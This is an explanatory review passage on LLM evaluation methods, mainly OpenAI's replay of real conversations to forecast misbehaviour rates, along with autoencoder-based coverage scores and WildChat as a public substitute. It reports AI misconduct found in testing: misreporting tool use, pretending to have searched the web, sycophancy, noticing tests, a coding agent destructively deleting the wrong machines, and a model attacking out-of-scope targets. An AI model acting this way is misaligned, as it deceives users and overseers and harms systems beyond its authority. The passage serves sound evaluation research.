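Bohacek and colleagues also checked the performance scores against weaknesses found in earlier research. Llama did badly on concepts related to dates, durations, palindromes and addition, all known problems. However, the method flagged more than 8,000 concepts as weaknesses, so some matches were likely.

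Bohacek and colleagues also compared their method more systematically with two other testing tools, AutoDetect and garak. AutoDetect uses language models to write increasingly difficult questions and grade the answers, and garak tests models for security and safety problems. The researchers had a model match each tool's categories to concepts, then checked whether their method also flagged the categories the tool had identified as weak.

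| Tool and model tested | Categories compared | Weak according to the tool | Of these, flagged by Competency Gaps | All categories flagged by Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect, Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma 2 2B | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |
| garak, Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The paper reports the 42 out of 43 as a 98 per cent recovery rate. But the method flagged 115 of the 116 categories, and a random choice of 115 would on average include between 42 and 43 of AutoDetect's weak ones. For Gemma the method flagged every category, so it could not have missed any. Even the result for garak and Llama is weak evidence, because a random choice of nine categories out of eleven would include all three weak ones about half the time. The method may find real problems that the other tools miss, but this comparison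 gives almost no evidence either way.

Bohacek and colleagues also count sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o, among the known weaknesses they recovered. Llama scored well on concepts such as "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best" and badly on concepts about politely rejecting requests. However, none of the ten benchmarks measures flattery in replies. A high score on a concept about helpfulness means that the model did well on questions that activated that concept, which could be about arithmetic.

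A small follow-up experiment is a more useful template for further work. Qwen3-4B had scored badly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", so Bohacek and colleagues wrote a logic problem about two people and gave it to the model ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in eight of the runs without names and three of the runs with them.

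With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The experiment also used only one problem and had no version with common English names, so any pair of names might have had the same effect. A team could easily settle both points with a few hundred problems and several sets of names. Even so, the experiment measured the effect of changing one thing, which the performance score alone can't do.

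### Average coverage and users' needs

A coverage score of 1 means that a concept is average for its benchmark, not that the benchmark tests it enough. If a team makes a benchmark ten times as large with the same mix of questions, the sums of 6, 3 and 0 become 60, 30 and 0, and the scores remain 2, 1 and 0. If the team instead adds questions that raise only the first sum, from 6 to 15, the mean rises from 3 to 6 and the second concept's coverage falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the team removed no questions about it.

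Bohacek and colleagues also call a concept "underrepresented" if it falls in the lowest tenth of those that are not missing. Every suite will therefore have underrepresented concepts, however well balanced it is.

None of these scores reflects what users do, so a concept with low coverage may be vital or irrelevant to a product. A developer could calculate the same scores for production traffic and compare them with the benchmarks' scores, but would need access to both the traffic and the model's internals. Bohacek and colleagues scored a collection of real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, but they treated it as another benchmark and did not use it to judge whether the others matched real use.

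Most concepts are also outside the scope of most benchmarks, so missing many of them is not necessarily a flaw. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30 per cent of all concepts. A language model classified only 9.8 per cent of Llama's concepts as relevant to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share ranged from 4.9 to 34.5 per cent across the twelve benchmarks assessed for relevance.

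Bohacek and colleagues had a language model pick out the missing concepts that seemed essential to each benchmark. One concept it picked for AGI Eval, a collection of human exam questions, was "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". This narrows the list, but it brings back the problem of deciding which categories matter. The model chose the concepts using a description of the benchmark, not evidence about what users need.

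### Wrong labels and missing features

A label can be wrong or broader than the feature it describes. For a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, the list of concepts missing from all ten benchmarks included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". But one of the ten benchmarks is MATH, and another analysis in the same paper found a group of MATH questions about angles and trigonometry. Either the label is misleading or other features respond to those questions, so a team that relied on the label would duplicate tests it already had.

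Labels can also seem odd but have an explanation. Llama 3.1 8B cannot process images, but it scored low on a concept about adjusting image contrast. Bohacek and colleagues looked at the text that activated the concept and found photo-editing tutorials, scripts and metadata. Reading examples is slow, but it is the most direct way to find out what a feature responds to.

The list of missing concepts also depends on the autoencoder. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama's results with an autoencoder trained on Gemma, they found similar themes but not the same concepts. Llama's autoencoder had about 2.8 times as many concepts and divided some subjects more finely. The figure of 314 therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the ten benchmarks, just as the number of clusters in Clio depends on more than Claude's users.

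In another check, Bohacek and colleagues recalculated the scores 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. The standard deviation of the coverage scores was 0.025, which is small compared with the average coverage of 1 but larger than the 0.0067 threshold for calling a concept missing. The check therefore doesn't show that the same 314 concepts would be missing each time.

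A concept that is absent from the autoencoder can't appear on the list. The autoencoder can learn only from what the model represents, and a model may have no feature for a medicine approved after its training or for slang it has rarely seen. The model could easily fail on these subjects, and the suite could have no tests of them even if it covered every concept on the list well. Competency Gaps has no figure for missing concepts comparable to the Good-Turing estimate, which indicates how much traffic belongs to kinds that a sample has missed.

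## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before release

A team can draw its tests at random from its own traffic, without needing a list of categories to choose them. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, in which a candidate model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what the released models did. OpenAI published a shorter account alongside it, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

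### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Staff draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody is tracking yet.
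4. Staff fix a grading prompt for each kind of fault, including any new ones. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast of the candidate's misbehaviour rate.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, staff run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

Staff sample individual messages rather than whole conversations, so long conversations count for more, as they do when Clio samples replies. The forecast is therefore a rate per reply, not the share of users who will encounter a fault.

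The candidate writes only one reply in each conversation, and everything before it, including the older model's replies, stays the same. The replay may therefore miss faults that develop from the candidate's own earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates, but they give no figures.

### Sample size and the grader's sensitivity

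A random sample is representative even of kinds of request that nobody has identified. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage therefore depends largely on replaying enough conversations and on having graders and an audit sensitive enough to find the faults in the replies.

If a fault occurs in a share p of replies, the team replays N conversations, and the grader recognises a share s of the cases, the expected number of cases found is

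N × p × s.

With 200,000 replays, a fault that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies will appear about ten times. A grader that detects 30 per cent of cases will flag about three of them. OpenAI can increase the number of replays by spending more on computing, but a larger sample won't help if the grader can't detect the fault.

For example, sycophancy is not among the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. If a replay had produced flattery like GPT-4o's, the researchers would have had to rely on the open-ended audit to find it.

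Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal a weak grader either. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it will miss about half in both the replay and real traffic, so the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are too low.

### Four releases and 20 kinds of fault

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before replying.

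GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation. Eleven of the 20 categories concern disallowed content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violence and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include falsely claiming to have finished work and presenting uncertain information as certain. For these nine, the grader also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its reply.

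Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumes each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. This set covers nine of the 20 categories, and OpenAI reports results on it in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results.

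### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

The most basic question for a release decision is whether the new model will show a fault more or less often than the old one. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

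Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change. In real traffic, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without the ties, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller difference than with the ties included. But the ties also reflect a weakness of fixed tests, which can't show which model is worse once every model passes.

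Both methods were wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000, but the actual rate rose from 53 to 89.

Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the replay was right in all four; the other nine come from the retrospective studies. The same categories also recur from one release to the next, so 12 out of 13 correct is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. The figure for large changes across all 20 categories is 84 per cent, but The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* presents the 92 per cent from these 13 cases as if it covered all 20.

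### Predicting how common it will be

OpenAI reports that the replay's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks because some faults are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a prediction that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

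The two forecasts differ more in individual categories. This table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
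| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tools best shows what the method can do, because the rate more than tripled and the replay came within 5 per cent of the new rate. In the last row, calculator hacking means using the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The replay predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled.

The replay was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because using the previous rate as the forecast gives an error equal to the size of the change. That error is therefore a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and less than 1.5 in the second. A team also doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into, so it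 can't use this difference to choose the better forecast.

### The registered tests

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, publicly filing their forecasts and statistical tests in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They predicted that the replay would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates or Challenging Prompts, and that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate.

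To compare forecasts, they used this score for each category:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample, and K is the number that the grader flagged. Lower scores are better, and a forecast gets a low score if it made the observed count likely. The researchers averaged the differences in score across categories. They then checked how often an average difference at least as favourable to the replay would arise if the sign of each category's difference were random.

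The replay did not beat the previous model's rates. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and a result at least this favourable would arise by chance about 66 per cent of the time. A few common faults largely determined the average, because the same proportional error affects many more replies when a fault is common. The replay did well on tools and badly on fabricated facts, which almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking then tipped the average against it. Without fabricated facts the average would have favoured the replay, but dropping a category after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of registering the test.

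For the comparison with Challenging Prompts, the researchers first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, but before looking at the validation results, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They began looking at the results on 21 April and then found two mistakes of their own. An error in the code had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts less accurate. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look worse.

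| Version of the forecasts | Chance of a result this good against previous rates | Chance of a result this good against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. It means that 24 of the 512 possible combinations of signs for nine categories would have been at least as favourable. Williams and colleagues do not call the result confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. Researchers who revise an analysis at that stage could choose revisions that help them, even without intending to. Such bias is unlikely here because both corrections made the replay's results look worse, but the evidence is still weaker than the April figure of 0.006 suggested.

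The Challenging Prompts baseline may also have been easy to beat. It measures failures on difficult conversations, so the researchers had to convert its scores into rates for ordinary traffic. For each category, they fitted a separate line to results from only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. With results from more models, the predictions might have been better.

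### Errors from the replay and errors from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the product accurately, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the rates in that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the replay environment, and any difference between that replay and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.

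In an invented example, the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the model's replay on its own conversations gives 10, and the replay on older conversations gives 15. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of 2, and using older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

The largest forecast errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, but the actual worst was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. An error that large can't be due to chance, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 implies only three or four faulty replies in 200,000, and the real rate implies about 70.

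Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the replays through different software from the live product, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. Even an improved replay may still miss faults in the live systems. Anthropic's server bugs of 2025 arose in the systems that served real users, so a replay on separate, healthy servers would have missed them.

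To protect privacy, OpenAI removes identifying information from conversations before replaying them, and this may also distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the removal may cause the grader to report fabricated facts where there are none, and that the effect may differ between models.

The error from using older conversations may not be small for every release. The four models were successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. For example, if a new release lets the model make phone calls, older conversations will contain almost no requests for them.

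### How common a new fault must be for the audit to find it

Williams and colleagues wanted to determine what a clean audit rules out. They assumed that the audit finds every new kind of fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5 per cent chance of missing at least one kind, which allows a 0.5 per cent chance of missing each of the ten.

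If a fault has rate θ and the sample contains N replies, the expected number of cases is λ = Nθ. For rare faults, the chance of seeing fewer than ten cases is very nearly

Σₖ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, with k running from 0 to 9.

This sum falls to 0.005 when λ is about 20. With N at about 700,000, the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 1 reply in 35,000 (0.00286 per cent). The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so if the assumptions hold, no new kind was more common than this threshold.

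The 3/n rule would give a limit about seven times lower for the same sample, because it requires only one case for discovery. Requiring ten cases raises the expected number needed from 3 to nearly 16, and allowing for ten possible kinds of fault raises it to 20. A fault just below the threshold would still occur nearly 30 times a day in a service that sends a million replies daily.

The 700,000 conversations came from GPT-5.4 after its release. Before release, the team had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to replay, for which the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average and have a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

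It is a strong assumption that the audit will always detect anything that occurs ten times. The evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but calculator hacking was only one fault, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the check.

OpenAI did a more direct test on a related system, the monitor it uses to find misbehaviour by coding agents. The monitor rates each case for severity from 0 to 4. According to the GPT-5.5 card, staff took human-labelled cases and removed the matching category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed many examples of a serious fault missing from the monitor's instructions. If the ChatGPT audit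 identified only half of the cases of a new fault, the threshold would double to about 1 in 17,500.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Williams and colleagues also checked how much evaluation awareness replays cause. They compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, its replays and several traditional evaluations on three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real or a test. Automated monitors searched the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being graded or supervised.

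| Source | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

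The classifier also easily recognised two of OpenAI's private evaluations, at rates of 98.9 and 99.5 per cent. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school work.

This is good evidence that replays of chat conversations look like normal use. But the comparison doesn't include Challenging Prompts, which also consist of real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its traditional evaluations come from production traffic and also look like normal use. The advantage of replays is therefore over tests written by people or models, and a stress test built from real conversations could have the same advantage.

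The results also don't mean that a model never suspects a replay, contrary to what The Decoder implies. In a discussion below a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter asked what prompts a model to mention being tested during a replay. A reply gave examples including tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them. It suggested that these surprises explain why models mention tests slightly more often in real use than in replays without simulated tools.

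### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying one chat reply is fairly simple, but a coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model use the real systems would also be risky, because it might delete data or leak secrets.

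Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They replayed the final turn of each session with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results. To make these realistic, they gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any failure;
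- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

For the realism test, a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 received the same conversation with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one. When the simulation had none of the extra help, the discriminator chose the simulated ending only 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each kind of help that the researchers tested on its own improved realism.

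The 49.5 per cent means that this discriminator could not distinguish the endings. Over eight rounds, the researchers had adjusted the simulator to avoid detection and the discriminator to detect it, but a different or more capable model might still detect differences that this discriminator missed. The simulator may also be less accurate when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, since the original session then offers little guidance. New kinds of fault seem most likely in these sessions.

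As another check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions. Its rates of misbehaviour in the replays were similar to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI says the differences were just about within the margins of error.

### Conversations left out of the replay

The ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. It used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded conversations with file attachments, because the researchers' software could not process them.

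Replaying more conversations can't close the coverage gap that these exclusions create. If someone uploads a contract and asks which clauses are risky, that conversation will not appear in the sample, however large it is. The results for ChatGPT also may not apply to products that other companies build on the API. People may choose Temporary Chat for subjects they don't want in their history, such as an illness or a crime, and excluding those chats would then remove some of the conversations that matter most.

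The paper does not report how much traffic the exclusions remove. If they removed 30 per cent, and the misbehaviour rate in that traffic were five times the rate in the rest, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2 times the forecast. These figures are hypothetical, but a gap of that size would be larger than the method's typical error. The check after release would not reveal it, because the researchers apply the same exclusions to the real conversations.

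There are good reasons for some of the exclusions. Using the conversations of people who have opted out would break a promise to them, and business customers expect confidentiality. For these groups, a team could instead write tests based on what it knows of their use, or ask business customers to run replays on their own records. Replaying conversations with attachments is a technical problem that OpenAI could solve.

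Williams and colleagues also got useful but weaker forecasts from WildChat, which outside researchers can use. The results for private traffic all come from OpenAI's staff. The registration is public, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the logs.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI was already using the method when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy if no other safeguards intervened. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that some estimates have significant biases.

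By July OpenAI had more confidence in the replay method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses replays of GPT-5.5 conversations to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. It compares two replays, one with each model, instead of comparing one replay with real traffic. If the replay environment makes every measured rate 30 per cent too low, the ratio between the models will still be right. The comparison can mislead if the environment affects one model more than the other.

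OpenAI forecast that the overall amount of disallowed content would stay about the same. Two changes appeared statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and bad responses about mental health would fall from about 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI used a 10 per cent significance level and did not correct for testing many categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

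The environment had improved by then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. However, OpenAI had changed the replay software so much since April that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use, which is the fifth step of the method. OpenAI says in the card that it will prioritise making this check possible in future.

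For coding agents, the replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed increases of a similar size, which supports the forecast. In one real case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

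In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported replays of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received 34 flags for severity 3 or higher and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The card's safety and alignment sections contain no forecast for ChatGPT conversations, where OpenAI had tested the method most thoroughly.

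Astra's lower number is harder to interpret than the earlier results. Its chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. A discriminator based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, so it was somewhat better than chance at telling them apart. OpenAI considers this the more informative measure because several different models had produced the original sessions.

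When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severity 3 flags. This is reassuring, but the exclusion covers only tasks where a model mentioned its suspicion. According to the card, Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, which the grader relies on, so some of the reduction could come from faults the grader now misses. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, so missed faults are unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

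The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, stress-tested the same model, Astra, by giving it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these figures may not match what it would do on real systems. Few coding sessions by employees would put a model in this situation, so replaying 54,218 of them would be unlikely to reveal this behaviour.

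## Testing with public or outdated conversations

Outside evaluators usually have no real conversations to replay, because privacy generally prevents developers from sharing them with academics, governments or safety organisations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, asked whether a public collection could serve instead. They did the work at OpenAI, so they could check the answer against private traffic, which outsiders could not do. Developers have a milder version of the problem, because a sample of their own traffic becomes outdated as users' requests change.

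### Who used WildChat

The public collection was WildChat, whose mix of requests differs from Claude.ai's, as Clio showed. To collect it, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI hosted free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Anyone could use them if they let the researchers release anonymised transcripts. The original version of WildChat has about 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Most are brief. In OpenAI's sample, about 67 per cent had no more than two user messages, and in 3 per cent the user sent only a greeting.

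*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that people who found a chatbot on Hugging Face were probably more technically literate than the average user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger version of WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer, 5.1 per cent of conversations were about programming and 3.5 per cent about creative writing. Among equally light users of WildChat, the figures were 14.5 and 21.6 per cent. WildChat's mix of subjects was closest to that of the heaviest Copilot users. However, Copilot is an imperfect stand-in for ChatGPT, because about half or more of its requests were simple factual lookups of the sort people type into a search engine.

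Two other gaps matter more for safety tests. People who know that strangers will read their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects. The public release of the larger version also omits conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), and those are most likely to provoke some kinds of disallowed content.

### How much accuracy the substitute loses

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. They graded the replies for the same faults as before and compared the fault rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations.

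These are probably geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very large errors. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts from private traffic have a geometric mean error of 1.75 and an ordinary mean of 2.6. Calculator hacking, which the replay underestimated by a factor of 21, accounts for most of the difference.

An evaluator who knew the previous model's real rates might not need WildChat to forecast the next model's. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a geometric mean error of about 1.8. The comparison with 2.44 is rough, because that figure covers three models, but it suggests that outsiders would gain a lot if developers published the rates they measure.

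Old rates do not help with a new kind of fault, and WildChat worked better in this case. When GPT-5.1 answered WildChat conversations, it showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

The paper also tested whether WildChat conversations could be used to predict which of two models would perform better on a given fault. The predictions were correct 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025), but an evaluator who relied on these predictions would choose the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

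Sheahan and Carroll give slightly different figures in the post accompanying the paper because they also included two older models, o3 and GPT-5. They found that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which means between about 1 and 110 per 100,000 for a real rate of 10 per 100,000. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, but some of this comes from faults that are common in every model. To avoid that effect, they also ranked the five models separately for each fault. The WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 over 18 categories, so WildChat captures some real differences between models.

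### Agentic faults and hidden reasoning

Tests using WildChat were least accurate for faults connected with agentic use. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 categories in this group, including lying about tools, promising work in the background and misrepresenting finished work. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others.

A larger error for the agentic categories is plausible, since WildChat contains almost no long tasks with tools, but a factor of 37 is doubtful. The same post gives an average error of 3.6 for the eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include all six agentic ones. No error factor can be below 1, so the agentic categories could average at most about 5.5 on the same calculation, and the 37 must come from a different one. These errors are labelled "raw" in the post, which may mean that the huge ratios produced by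 near-zero forecasts were not limited. A separate score that allows for small counts was also significantly worse for the agentic categories, which is better evidence that WildChat is weak there.

All of these results come from ChatGPT, where long agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat could be an even poorer guide to how coding agents behave.

Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect misaligned behaviour. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. With the two extra models, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. But in one category, concealed uncertainty (where a model presents a guess as certain), the error roughly tripled, probably because the reply alone seldom shows that the model had doubts.

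OpenAI's staff also replayed WildChat with the company's full set of product safeguards, so both sets of rates describe the same system. An outside evaluator using the API may get a different system prompt, tools and filters. The figure of 2.44 is therefore closer to a best case than to what an outsider should expect.

### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Companies can't share private traffic with one another, so a public collection also helps in comparing their models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. They then used GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing anything it classed as misaligned, without giving it a list of faults to look for.

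They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial multi-turn conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. Across the eleven models in both sets of results, the rank correlation was 0.973. Moving one model two places in a ranking of eleven would give the same correlation with the original ranking.

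Such close agreement is surprising because most WildChat conversations are short and mundane. OpenAI offers two explanations. Behaviour in ordinary conversations may reflect a general tendency that also appears when the stakes are high, which would make WildChat useful for studying much more than everyday faults. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. One way to find out would be to compare the WildChat results with Petri's results for deception alone.

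Release dates may also explain part of the match. Both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better on both tests, the tests can rank models in the same order even when they measure different things. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would check this. The match is also slightly uncertain because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates.

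Another concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour replies from other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share this bias.

### How fast a sample of traffic ages

The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 doesn't show how much age alone matters, because WildChat is two to three years older than the private traffic but also has different users and almost no tools.

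Requests can change quickly. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of requests between the start of April and the end of September 2024, and requests to find a website fell from 5.3 to 1.7 per cent. From these two falls alone, the total variation distance between the two periods is at least 0.168. A test suite that matched Copilot's traffic perfectly in April would therefore have needed at least 17 of every 100 tests replaced by October to match it again.

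Individual users changed little over those months. Most of the shift came from new users, whose habits differed from those of earlier users. If a product is gaining users quickly, its developer's samples will probably become outdated quickly, and the developer could check by sampling new users separately.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how a model trained on one set of user prompts performs on another. Their method, LENS, used 479,000 English opening messages from WildChat. They divided these by date (12 equal batches), by how early and how heavily people used the chatbots, and by place (nine, including California, Paris and Tokyo). This gave 192 pairings of training prompts with test prompts from a different period, group or place.

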